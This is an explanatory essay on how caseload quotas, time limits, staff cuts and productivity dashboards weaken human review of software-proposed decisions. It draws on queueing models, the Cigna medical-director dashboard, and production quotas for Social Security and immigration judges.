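# How caseload quotas, time limits and staff cuts weaken human review of automated decisions

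## What human review is for, and who decides how long it takes

Human review means that a person checks a proposed decision before it takes effect and has the power to change it. Insurers, benefit agencies, hospitals, courts and patent offices all use some form of human review. In much of this work, software now proposes the decision, such as denying a claim, stopping a payment or marking a scan as clear, and a staff member approves or changes it.

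Lawmakers rely on human review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper about patent offices, courts and peer review, points out that such rules rest on the assumption that reviewers can scrutinise what they approve, whatever the volume.

### Why put a person there

The most obvious reason to have a person review automated decisions is to catch errors. Software misreads documents and matches the wrong records, and these mistakes are easier to fix before a decision takes effect than after.

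A person can also weigh facts that the software lacks. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives the example of a welfare system handling a claim where income records conflict with the income the claimant declared, or where nobody has documented the claimant's hardship. Fixed criteria handle such cases badly, and the EDPS wants the software to pass them to a person early enough for that person to make an informed decision.

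Another reason for human review is that someone has to answer for a denied claim, and software cannot. This reason is the most contested, because an organisation can blame a reviewer without giving them the means to avoid it. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that reviewers carry responsibility for decisions while executives and engineers keep the power over them. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone".

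According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, relied on oncologists to catch wrong recommendations, but many oncologists lacked both the time and the tools to challenge them.

The presence of a reviewer is weak evidence that anyone checked the decision. In substantive review, the reviewer examines the evidence well enough to find an error and can act on it. In nominal review, the reviewer approves the proposed decision without examining it. The two can look identical in the files, since both leave an approval with a name and a date.

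### One case at a review desk

In an invented example, a city agency pays housing support and uses software to compare the income tenants declare with the wages employers report. One tenant, a hospital cleaner, declared 1,150 euros for March, but the wage database shows 2,300. The software proposes stopping the support and reclaiming March's payment. The reviewer's screen shows the two figures, the proposal, a risk score and a link to fourteen pages of documents.

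A reviewer first works out what kind of statement is on the screen. "Undeclared income: 1,150 euros" is an inference from two database entries, though it looks like a fact. Naito calls this step triage and separates it from judgement (is the inference right?) and response (the letter, correction or phone call that has to follow). To judge the inference, the reviewer reads the documents. Page nine is a payslip from a different payroll company than the one in the database. The tenant is a cleaner whose employer changed payroll companies in March, and both companies reported the same month's wages. The tenant declared the right amount. Finding this takes about ten minutes, and it helps to notice that the reported total of 2,300 euros is exactly twice 1,150.

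A reviewer can accept the software's proposal with one click, and the software then writes the letter and closes the case. To override the proposal, or decide differently from it, a reviewer in this agency must enter a reason code, write a paragraph, attach the payslip and get a supervisor's signature. The case stays in the reviewer's list as unfinished work until the supervisor signs.

Stopping the support is therefore the default outcome, meaning the decision that results, or takes the least effort to produce, when the reviewer does no further work. Whoever designs the screen picks the default outcome, sometimes without meaning to. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which law students checked debt-collection files against a list of legal requirements. At ten minutes, the website saved the answers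 and marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. The experiment needed some rule for unfinished answers, but this one favoured the debt collector whenever a student ran out of time.

Reviewers with time to spare may still accept a machine's answer without enough checking. This tendency is called automation bias, and researchers have measured it even in experienced radiologists.

### Where the minutes come from

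In the invented agency, nobody decided how long the reviewer has for the cleaner's case. Eight reviewers handle 480 proposals a day, and each has about seven hours for casework, which leaves about seven minutes per proposal. This is the per-case time budget, the working time a reviewer can give each case, whether managers set it openly or it results from staffing and volume.

The same seven minutes also appear as a caseload quota and a handle time. A caseload quota is a required number of cases per day, month or year, and here managers tell staff to close sixty a day. Handle time is the number of minutes an organisation allots to, or records for, one type of case, and the agency's planning system lists it as seven. The reasoning is circular, because reviewers who must close sixty cases a day will average seven minutes, and a planner who looks up that average next year will conclude that a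 case needs seven minutes.

Suppose that substantive review takes twelve minutes per case on average, including any overrides it leads to. Reviewing all 480 proposals this way would take 96 hours. Review capacity is the total reviewer time available for substantive review in a period, here 56 hours a day. Coverage is review capacity divided by the time substantive review of every case would take, here about 58 per cent. If reviewers check some cases fully and accept the rest without a real check, roughly two tenants in five get nominal review.

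The Superior Court of Los Angeles County has a real review desk like this, except that debt buyers rather than software write the proposals. Debt buyers are companies that buy unpaid debts and collect on them. Defendants respond in only 6 per cent of the county's debt-collection cases. When a defendant doesn't respond, the debt buyer can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without a contest, and court attorneys check the request against more than a dozen statutory requirements. They manually review as many as 30,000 requests a year, and the files that Worledge and colleagues sampled averaged about 55 pages.

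The attorneys spend about four minutes on each request. The researchers estimated this from the number of requests per week and the attorney-hours set aside for them, not from a court policy or direct timing. Their research assistants, law students with written guidelines, took 14.1 minutes per case. Attorneys who have seen hundreds of these files surely work faster than students, so the real shortfall is smaller than the ten-minute gap suggests. Still, four minutes for 55 pages is under five seconds a page. Reviewing 30,000 requests a year at four minutes each takes 2,000 hours, or about one full-time post. At fourteen minutes each, it would take three and a half posts.

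The court had granted every request in a random sample of just over ninety. The research team found that six had defects that should have blocked judgment altogether, such as a debt too old to sue over. Review at this pace let serious defects through, but the audit cannot show that lack of time was the cause, because nobody gave the same attorneys more time and the court has no standard checklist like the one the students used.

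An agency that treated review time as a safety matter would identify the error it most needed to catch, find out how long catching it takes, and hire enough reviewers to allow that time. The time would differ by task. The EDPS notes that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving is quick, while judging whether it shows an offence takes longer. In Los Angeles, as in the invented agency, the number of staff and cases instead determines how long reviewers can spend on each case.

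### Quotas before AI

These pressures predate AI. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who all make discretionary decisions about people and have caseloads that are too large. He cites an observer who watched a court deal with 72 per cent of its cases in a minute or less. Legal-aid lawyers with 80 to 100 clients were actively working for only about a dozen of them.

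Lipsky argues that such officials have to ration their attention, and that how they ration it becomes the policy the public actually gets. They sort people into types, follow routines, and keep their best work for a few. In *Rationing Services*, a chapter of the same book, he compares them to factory workers facing production quotas, who arrange the job so they can get through it and win back some time.

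Targets make this worse because agencies count closed cases but can hardly see how well anyone handled them, since the work happens in private and the worker writes the record. In one of Lipsky's examples, housing inspectors raised their output by inspecting more buildings, with less time and lower standards for each. During the Nixon administration, federal auditors checked welfare offices for people wrongly accepted but ignored people wrongly turned away, which gave caseworkers a reason to avoid only the first kind of error.

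Lipsky was also sceptical that hiring more staff would help, because extra staff tend to bring in extra cases, much as new lanes on the Long Island Expressway filled with traffic until it was as congested as before. If the same holds for review desks, hiring will not give reviewers more time per case unless somebody also limits how many cases reach them.

American administrative lawyers treated the same problem as one of management. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, called for "positive caseload management" in *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits*. Agencies were to set standards for accuracy, timeliness and fairness, continuously measure their decisions against them, and use the results to find what needed fixing. Agencies' caseloads were already large and have since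 grown. They now decide more cases than all the federal courts established under Article III of the Constitution combined, according to Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*.

ACUS's recommendation built on the work of the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw. As *The New Due Process* (Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer, 2027) describes his view, fairness lies in how managers design and oversee a system of decisions. Appeals are the usual alternative, but when an agency makes errors on a large scale, individual appeals will leave many of them undiscovered, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice*. ACUS renewed its advice in 2021.

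Caseload management in this sense treats speed as one aim among several, but the people under it did not always experience it that way. In 1978 a Social Security judge named Nash sued over the agency's new monthly production goals, its peer review programme and its "Quality Assurance System". The agency had introduced the quality checks and output targets together, and Nash argued that all three measures infringed the judges' independence, according to the court opinion hosted by Justia.

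### When decision support becomes the decision

Organisations often describe their software as decision support, meaning that it recommends and a person decides. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the tool. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence that the tool was in effect making the decisions, because officers should follow a good recommendation. Judging that also requires knowing whether the officers could have disagreed without undue difficulty.

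Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when an override was proper. Some local managers discouraged overrides or banned them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but management rewarded them for the number issued.

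Human review can weaken without any announced change. At first, staff check a new tool's proposals with some care. Then the volume per person rises. Accepting a proposal takes a minute and disagreeing takes twenty, so reviewers disagree only in glaring cases. Overrides become rare, and a manager may take the low rate as proof that the tool is accurate and the checking excessive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each decision by a person the strongest and slowest form of control, one that "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". The EDPS says organisations should presume that a system is deciding by itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and should design the oversight accordingly.

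Clyde thinks the problem is more basic, because an organisation with enough staff to review every decision faithfully could have those staff make the decisions and would not need the automation. This is too strong as a general claim, since checking an answer can be quicker than producing one. When Worledge and colleagues gave half of their 66 law students an AI tool that cited the relevant passages in each file, those students were 25.9 per cent faster on the average requirement and 6.0 per cent more accurate. But Clyde is right about the motive. An organisation that buys software to save labour has to cut working time somewhere, and reviewers' time is an obvious choice.

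An organisation may also book a saving, which means deducting an expected saving from a budget whether or not it has been achieved. Suppose the housing agency's finance office expects the software to take over a quarter of the reviewers' work, and removes two of the eight posts from next year's budget. The software still sends 480 proposals a day, so each remaining reviewer's daily quota rises from sixty cases to eighty. The time for each case falls from seven minutes to five and a quarter, and coverage drops from 58 per cent to 44. Unless the checks have become quicker or the proposals more accurate, more reviewers will click "accept" without opening page nine, and more tenants like the cleaner will lose their support because of a payroll company's duplicate entry.

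## The arithmetic of review capacity

The housing agency's reviewers had seven minutes for cases that needed twelve. Naito writes this constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases that arrive in a period, L is the number of minutes needed to review one properly, and C is the number of review minutes available in that period. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers have to skip some cases or review every case less thoroughly, and either way they find a smaller share of the errors.

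Let p be the share of proposals that are wrong and d the share of wrong proposals that reviewers detect. Reviewers then catch V × p × d errors in a period and miss V × p × (1 − d). An organisation normally sees only the errors it catches.

As Naito acknowledges, nobody has calibrated the model against an institution's records, so it shows which quantities matter but not how many minutes a particular kind of case needs. Naito's evidence that reviewers catch fewer errors when they have less time comes from patent examination, where examiners with fewer hours per application grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average.

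### Fewer reviewers, more missed errors

A hypothetical benefits office has twelve reviewers, each with 120 hours a month for casework, or 86,400 minutes in total. Software sends them 9,600 proposals a month, and a proper review takes 18 minutes. Reviewing every proposal would take 172,800 minutes, so the reviewers have time to review only half of them properly.

Suppose 5 per cent of the proposals, or 480 a month, are wrong, and a full review catches 80 per cent of errors. If the reviewers fully check a random half of the cases and accept the rest unread, they see 240 wrong proposals and catch 192. The other 288 errors take effect. The table shows what happens if the office then cuts four posts, and if volume later rises by a quarter.

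| | Coverage | Wrong proposals | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve reviewers, 9,600 cases | 50% | 480 | 192 | 288 |
| Eight reviewers, 9,600 cases | 33% | 480 | 128 | 352 |
| Eight reviewers, 12,000 cases | 27% | 600 | 128 | 472 |

When volume rises, the eight reviewers do as many full checks as before and catch the same 128 errors, but 120 more errors get past them each month. A monthly report of errors caught would show no change. After the staff cut, caught errors fall from 192 to 128, and a manager may mistake that drop for an improvement in the software.

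Better software lowers the error rate, but the number of missed errors also depends on the number of applications. In Naito's example, AI triples the applications an agency receives while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals still rise by half.

Reviewers rarely divide their work as neatly as the table assumes. They may instead give every case nine minutes, and the result then depends on how quickly they find errors. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of AI-assisted work, assumes that each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the minute before. If 18 minutes of checking still catches 80 per cent of errors, nine minutes catches about 55 per cent on a curve of that shape, and the twelve reviewers miss about 215 errors instead of 288. Eight reviewers have six minutes per case, and they catch about 199 errors and miss 281. If the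 caseload rises to 12,000, those eight have 4.8 minutes per case. They then catch more errors, about 209, but a smaller share of the total, and miss 391.

That assumption doesn't hold for every error. The cleaner's payslip was on page nine, so a reviewer who stopped at page five would have missed it. For errors like this, half a review may be almost useless, and checking half the cases in full protects more people than skimming all of them.

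### The override ceiling

A time budget also limits how often reviewers can disagree with the software. Suppose that accepting a proposal takes 2 minutes, overriding it takes 20, and managers allow an average of 4. If reviewers override a share x of their cases, their average is 2 + 18x minutes. That reaches 4 when x is one ninth, so they can override at most 11 per cent of cases. In general:

maximum override share = (minutes allowed − minutes to accept) ÷ (minutes to override − minutes to accept)

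This formula does not include the share of proposals that are wrong. When 5 per cent are wrong, a ceiling of 11 per cent on overrides leaves some room. But the error rate can jump, for instance when a wage database starts sending duplicate entries. If 300 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, reviewers can override only 111 of them, even if they recognise every error at a glance. They must either accept the other 189, knowing that they are wrong, or miss their target.

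Even this ceiling is optimistic, because two minutes is very little time to read a file before accepting. If accepting takes three minutes, the ceiling drops to about 6 per cent, and if it takes four, the ceiling is zero. An override rate of 5 or 10 per cent is therefore weak evidence about the software's accuracy unless one also knows the time budget.

Managers can increase the share of cases that reviewers are able to override, without adding review time, by making overrides less work. If the agency stopped requiring the supervisor's signature and the written paragraph, and an override then took eight minutes, reviewers could override up to a third of their cases and still average four minutes per case.

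### Why queues push managers to cut minutes

Cases arrive unevenly, which monthly totals don't show, so an office that staffs for its average load will fall behind even if it has estimated that average correctly. Say a team can supply 100 hours of review a day, and 80 hours of work arrive on Monday and 120 on Tuesday. The average is 100, but the team ends Tuesday 20 hours behind because Monday's 20 unused hours cannot be carried over. Later quiet days will clear some of the backlog and busy days will add to it, but without spare capacity nothing reliably brings it down, and it tends to grow over time.

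Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how steep this effect is. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the average wait before a reviewer opens a case is a product of three factors:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per case

Here ρ is the load as a share of capacity, or V × L ÷ C, and c measures how much cases differ in length (the standard deviation divided by the mean). In this model, cases arrive at random and the reviewing team acts as a single server.

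Suppose one reviewer needs 18 minutes for the average case and c is 1, which makes the middle factor 1 as well. At 80 per cent load, a case waits 72 minutes on average. The average wait rises to 162 minutes at 90 per cent, nearly six hours at 95 per cent, and about 30 working hours at 99 per cent. A planner who staffs to 99 per cent load instead of 80 to avoid idle time therefore multiplies the wait by about 25. At 100 per cent, the wait grows without limit. Several reviewers who share a queue keep waits shorter at the same load, but their waits also grow without limit at 100 per cent.

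The benefits office is far beyond that point, since its load is twice its capacity. If its twelve reviewers insisted on 18 minutes per case, the backlog would grow by 4,800 cases every month. After half a year 28,800 cases would be waiting, and a new claimant would wait six months for a decision. (This uses Little's law, which says that the expected wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which staff complete cases.)

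Few managers could let that continue. Hiring needs a budget, and refusing claims or missing deadlines may be illegal, but a manager can cut the minutes per case this week. At 95 per cent load, cutting each review by a tenth, from 18 minutes to 16.2, lowers the load to 85.5 per cent and the average wait by nearly three quarters, from 342 minutes to about 96. Anyone can see the shorter queue within days, but the additional errors that reviewers miss may never come to light.

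Reviewers who are short of time have reason to leave some drafts unchecked, even without being told to. Bartolucci and Vivo work out how a reviewer should divide scarce time if delays and missed errors both do harm. The reviewer should check an AI draft only if its apparent risk of error is above a threshold, and should spend longest on the riskiest drafts. The threshold equals the harm from holding up the queue, divided by the product of the effectiveness of checking and the harm from a missed error. It rises as the queue gets busier. In one illustrative calculation, risky drafts become more common, the extra checking they need congests the queue, and the threshold climbs from about 11 to 33 per cent. Reviewers then approve drafts that have a one-in-four chance of being wrong without checking them. This differs from automation bias, because a reviewer can distrust the software and still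 have no time to check its drafts.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, reach a similar result for systems where software decides most cases and sends the uncertain ones to people. The best policy in their model sends fewer cases to people as the backlog grows. When case volume and software unreliability are together too high, no policy can both meet the safety standard and keep the queue from growing without limit.

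These results apply to ideal decision-makers who count all the harm an error causes. A real agency may bear the burden of delays itself, while tenants bear most of the harm from wrongly stopped payments. Such an agency would set the threshold higher than the optimal level in the models.

Review time cut in a busy month may also be hard to restore. In *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, Oliva and Sterman (2001) built a model of service quality and calibrated it to a consumer lending centre at a major British bank, using statistical estimates, interviews, observation and archival data. They found that temporary increases in demand permanently eroded service standards. A surge could have the same lasting effect in the housing agency, because its planners estimate handle time from past averages, although a review desk differs from a loan centre.

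Some missed errors return as complaints and appeals, which take up more reviewer time. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI can rescue an overloaded team only if checking plus expected rework takes less time than handling the case by hand. In their example, handling a case by hand takes an hour. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15 per cent of cases come back and need more than two further hours on average. Mean time per case falls to 0.85 hours, but the occasional very long case holds up everything behind it, so cases wait longer than under manual handling unless the manual team was already above about 76 per cent load. An organisation that tracks only average handling time would record an improvement while its queue got longer.

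### When demand keeps growing

Naito's central proposition is that if load grows by the same percentage each year while capacity grows linearly, because the institution hires a similar number of people each year, load will eventually exceed capacity, however much slack the institution had at the start. Extra capacity delays this surprisingly little. If load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling capacity postpones the crossing by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95 per cent cut in load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth in load helps more. If capacity is flat, halving that growth from 30 to 15 per cent nearly doubles the time left.

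Review load is the number of cases (V) multiplied by the time each takes (L), so it can grow by 30 per cent without a dramatic rise in cases. If 15 per cent more cases arrive each year and each takes 13 per cent longer to review, load grows by 30 per cent.

The proposition does not apply to an institution whose review capacity compounds at least as fast as its load. For human reviewers this would mean expanding the workforce by 30 per cent every year. Mechanical checks are a more realistic solution where they work. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of work that AI makes cheaper to produce, gives an example in which machines can check 20 per cent of the output and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60 per cent is checked. If volume doubles, the share falls to 40 per cent, but if machines could do all the checking it would stay at 100 per cent. A simple rule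 that flagged reported wages of exactly twice the declared amount would have caught the cleaner's duplicate entry at any volume. Human capacity could also shrink in the longer run if junior staff lose the practice that makes them good reviewers, though Gan notes that this prediction remains untested.

Naito applies the proposition only where anyone can file, as in courts and patent offices, and excludes a hospital whose fixed medical staff use AI on a caseload that the hospital controls. Compound growth is also limited, because a city has a finite number of tenants. And when people start using AI to write applications, volume may jump once instead of every year. For many benefit agencies, the realistic danger is a few years in which applications grow rapidly and hiring can't keep up.

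Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for signs that such growth has begun. They define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service and happens because AI tools make requests easier to produce. They used language models to search 13 areas of government in 12 countries and checked the results by hand. A case counted only if there was evidence that demand had changed, a plausible way for AI to have caused the change, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed it to AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 in 11 countries met these criteria, and government officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of them.

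Both V and L are rising in these cases. Requests became more numerous in 60 per cent of them, longer or more complex in 90 per cent, and both in half. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most of the people involved appear to be acting in good faith, and some may have valid claims that the paperwork used to deter them from making.

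The study cannot show how common these surges are or how much of the growth AI caused. Only 25 of the cases have volume figures over time, and in some of those, volume began rising before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Officials with a backlog may also find it easier to blame AI than their own staffing. Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects so far as moderate and don't expect services to collapse.

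The workload of Australia's Fair Work Commission, a workplace tribunal, rose by an estimated 70 per cent in three years, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*. That is about 19 per cent a year. The tribunal partly blames AI-assisted claims that are longer, sometimes inaccurate and slower to resolve.

Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, rose by 54 per cent in 2025 to nearly 3,500, as The Brussels Times reported in *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. The office said chatbots were directing more people to it. It opened 492 inquiries, 19 per cent more than the year before, but the rate fell from about 18 to 14 inquiries per hundred complaints. The rate may have fallen because chatbots led people to submit more complaints that the office has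 no power to investigate, or because its staff were stretched. These totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Governments can respond by suppressing demand or by adding capacity. In 17 per cent of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues found, governments made submitting harder, for example by restricting access. Such measures work quickly, but they keep out people with genuine claims, and a limit on the number of requests does not stop someone from sending a 4,000-page letter. In 25 per cent, governments introduced their own AI tools, usually for a single step such as sorting comments or spotting forged medical certificates. If these tools start proposing decisions, someone will still have to review those proposals.

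Some governments plan to reduce capacity as demand grows. In May 2026 the Dutch research organisation TNO warned in *When AI floods government services* that a sharp rise in requests would require more processing capacity. In October the Dutch government announced that it would use AI to cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15 per cent of the total, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, responded that AI-written complaints can increase the need for staff, and that the government had hired again after earlier cuts. The plan doesn't specify how many of the jobs involve reviewing decisions. But if an agency lost 15 per cent of its review capacity while its load grew by 70 per cent, as the Australian tribunal's did, its coverage would halve.

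## How quotas and productivity dashboards set the pace

Staffing and volume determine how long a team can spend on its average case, but an individual reviewer can still decide to give a difficult file half an hour. Caseload quotas discourage reviewers from doing so, as do productivity dashboards, screens or spreadsheets that show how much work each person has completed.

### From average to target

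Organisations usually have a good reason to record how long cases take, as the housing agency's planners do. A manager might then send the whole team a monthly list of everybody's times, which shows the slower reviewers that they are slower. Because some reviewers get harder types of case, the manager might then convert each person's times into a single score that compares them with the average for each type. Once that score appears in annual appraisals, the team's average of seven minutes becomes a target for each reviewer.

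The target can also tighten without anyone intending it. Suppose four of the eight reviewers average six minutes per case and the other four average eight. If the slower four speed up to seven minutes, the team's average falls to about six and a half. If a planner resets the standard to that average next year, those four will be too slow again.

### The Cigna dashboard

Former doctors at the American health insurer Cigna describe much the same sequence, though the company disputes their account. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, examines two of Cigna's monthly dashboards from early 2022 and centres on Debby Day, a medical director there from 2005 to 2022.

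Medical directors are doctors who decide whether the insurer will pay for a treatment. Nurses can approve requests, but many states require a doctor to make the final decision to deny one, so Day mostly saw cases that a nurse wanted to deny or was unsure about. She checked the nurses' work closely and found serious mistakes. One nurse had recommended denying an ultrasound of the neck as unnecessary, when the patient had an injured hip and needed the scan. These reviews were separate from PXDX, the software that ProPublica says Cigna's doctors used to reject claims quickly.

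Cigna shared the dashboard with more than 70 of its doctors, who could compare their output with their colleagues'. It listed a handle time for each type of task, including four minutes for a prior authorisation (advance approval for an expensive procedure or medicine), two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half minutes for hospital discharge decisions. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took to issue a decision, but Day and others understood them as the maximum they should spend.

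Cigna had used dashboards for years, but Day said they began to count for more in evaluations around 2019. That February her boss wrote that "transaction volume", a figure on the dashboard, was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. In October 2020 Cigna put her on a performance improvement plan, which required her to raise her score to at least 70 per cent, slightly below the median for medical directors. If she failed, the company could dismiss her. She appealed to human resources, where an employee replied that her supervisor appreciated her attention to detail but had metrics "that he must hold everyone to".

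Day kept asking how Cigna measured quality. She said she and others had also asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, but nobody would tell them. In a call she recorded, her boss said nobody was asking her not to do quality work, then went back to discussing her productivity. She did not change her approach, and retired in 2022.

### What the score rewards

Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score, so the journalists worked out a formula that fitted the dashboard:

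score = (number of cases × minutes allotted per case) ÷ minutes worked

For a doctor who handles several types of case, the top line of the formula adds up all the types. The formula reproduced the scores of 87 per cent of the doctors listed, and its result was within one or two percentage points for all but one of the others.

If a doctor works 160 hours (9,600 minutes) in a month and completes 1,200 cases, each credited at four minutes, she earns credit for 4,800 minutes and scores 50 per cent. To reach 70 per cent, she has to complete 1,680 cases, which cuts her average time per case from 8 minutes to 5.7. To score 100 per cent, she would have to complete 2,400 cases, at an average of four minutes each. If meetings take up part of her 160 hours, she has even less time per case.

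The credit for a case is the same however long the file is and whatever the doctor finds in it. Day's boss told her that some types of case were allotted more time because they were harder, but that doesn't help with an unusually hard case of an ordinary type. A doctor who spends twenty minutes correcting a nurse's mistake gets credit for four minutes. To keep her average at 70 per cent, she then has to complete more than eight other cases in four minutes each.

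Cigna said the journalists' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, and that calculations based on it might be too, but did not specify any error. It denied that the figure was a productivity score, and said it compared the time doctors spent on medical judgement with the time they spent on other work, such as meetings and training. The reconstructed formula partly fits this description. A doctor who takes exactly the allotted time for each case and spends 30 per cent of the month in meetings would score 70 per cent. But a doctor with no meetings who takes 5.7 minutes over each case allotted four minutes would get the same score. Some doctors also scored above 100 per cent, which would be impossible if the figure were a share of working time.

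Cigna said it used the dashboard mainly to make sure it had enough doctors, not to evaluate them or track their speed. It later added that managers might use the metric as "one data point" when a doctor was a significant outlier. It said it did not tie pay to denials or handle times. It also said it expects thorough, independent reviews and forbids doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation, but wants quick decisions because many requests are urgent. It described Day as a disgruntled former employee whose plan was meant to help her meet "the most basic standards", and said it had found no wrongdoing when she complained internally. Cigna was reassessing its use of the dashboard because it had caused "inadvertent confusion".

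The emails, the recorded call and the improvement plan are good evidence that managers pressed at least one doctor to work faster, but they don't show how many patients Cigna wrongly refused as a result. Measuring that would require rechecking a sample of decisions by fast and slow doctors.

### Why measured speed crowds out accuracy

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the underlying problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered a worker who divides attention between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. For a reviewer, the measured task is closing cases and the unmeasured one is checking them properly.

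In their model, the worker's pay is αx + β, where x is measured output, α is the reward for each unit of it and β is a fixed wage. The burden of the worker's effort is C(t₁ + t₂), where t₁ is attention to checking and t₂ is attention to output. Because the burden depends only on total attention, moving an hour from checking to output makes the work no more tiring but raises pay whenever α is above zero. A worker who cares only about pay and effort will therefore stop checking altogether. If the housing agency paid one euro per closed case, a reviewer who took twelve minutes over each would earn five euros an hour, and one who clicked "accept" every minute would earn sixty.

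Holmström and Milgrom then assume that the work is worthless if the worker completely neglects the unmeasured task. In that case, the employer does best to set α to zero and pay a fixed wage. People still work because the model assumes that they are willing to make some effort without a bonus and, up to that level of effort, will divide their time as the employer prefers. More generally, the harder one part of a job is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for the other parts that compete with it for attention.

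Real reviewers are less self-interested than this. Day kept checking files carefully even when it put her job at risk. But a dashboard can still make a team less careful if people like her leave and those who keep up with the pace stay.

Accuracy can also be measured, though with difficulty. The Regulatory Review describes how some agencies have dedicated staff who recheck a sample of decisions. Holmström and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality closely. They argue against rewarding output alone, and an employer that measured both output and accuracy could justify some reward for speed.

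### Decision targets for Social Security judges

Public adjudicators work under similar pressure. In 2007 the US Social Security Administration told each of its administrative law judges, who hear appeals from people it has refused disability benefits, to issue 500 to 700 decisions a year. A judge working 2,000 hours a year would have 2.9 to 4 hours for each case, including the hearing.

The aim was to reduce a backlog, and delay in this system harms applicants. *Social Security Disability* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the average wait at the hearing stage was still about a year in 2020. Between 2008 and 2019, 1.2 per cent of applicants who appealed died before receiving a final decision.

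The agency told GAO that it had used trend data and input from some regional managers to set the target, but it had not documented the process and had never formally reviewed the target. Meanwhile, the average case file had grown five-fold, so a judge who spent the same number of hours on each case would have had a fifth of the time for each page. Of the 54 judges who answered GAO's survey, 47 thought the target was too high, though GAO surveyed only six offices and cautions against generalising from them. Managers responded to missed targets with anything from an informal talk to formal discipline.

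GAO recommended regular reviews of the target, and the agency generally agreed. Melissa McIntosh, president of the judges' union, complained in Federal Times' *Set up to fail* (2021) that GAO had not done a time study to measure how long cases take.

The union had already sued in 2013, claiming that judges sometimes awarded benefits they might otherwise have refused, in order to clear cases faster (Ohlemacher, 2013, *Judges sue Social Security over case 'quotas'*). An award is quicker because the claimant has no reason to appeal, so the judge can write a less defensive decision. According to Courthouse News, the union's president said that he had never awarded benefits to save time and could not name a judge who had.

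A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2015. Posner (2015), in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*, accepted that a higher quota can reduce quality, and compared the judges to poultry workers who leave more bone in the chicken when the conveyor belt speeds up. But he considered this an unintended effect of a genuine production quota, and concluded that the quota did not violate the judges' legal independence. He also mentioned evidence that the judges who decide the most cases award benefits more often. This fits the union's claim, but judges who are more generous may also be faster, with or without a quota.

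Social Security judges and Cigna's doctors disagree about which decision is quicker. Cigna argued that pressure for speed could not favour denials, because a denial requires a deeper review and a letter, so approving everything would be faster. Day and another former medical director said denials were quicker, because the nurse had already written the wording and the doctor only had to paste it in. They said staff called this "click and close". Cigna said it did not know the term. A quota pushes reviewers towards whichever decision is quicker, so the same pressure can produce wrongful awards in one office and wrongful refusals in another.

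GAO separately recommended that the Social Security Administration publish measures of its judges' accuracy and consistency as well as their timeliness, and it lists that recommendation as open. As of August 2024, the agency maintained that it already had measures to ensure that judges follow policy and decide enough cases to a good standard.

### Quotas for immigration judges

Immigration judges decide whether the US government may deport someone. They work for the Justice Department, whose Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR) runs their courts. In 2018, with more than 650,000 cases waiting, EOIR's performance plan required each judge to complete 700 cases a year for a satisfactory rating. A judge who completed fewer than 560 was rated unsatisfactory.

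The average at the time was 678, according to Justice Department figures in TheBlaze's *Department of Justice sets new quotas for immigration judges to clear backlog* (2018), so a judge with average output would be rated as needing improvement. EOIR's director, James McHenry, also told judges by email that they would be able to follow their own results in real time on a dashboard, which he expected to have ready that April (McHenry, 2018). He defended such metrics as nothing new. Mother Jones' *Sessions* (2018) notes that GAO had recommended completion goals for the immigration courts.

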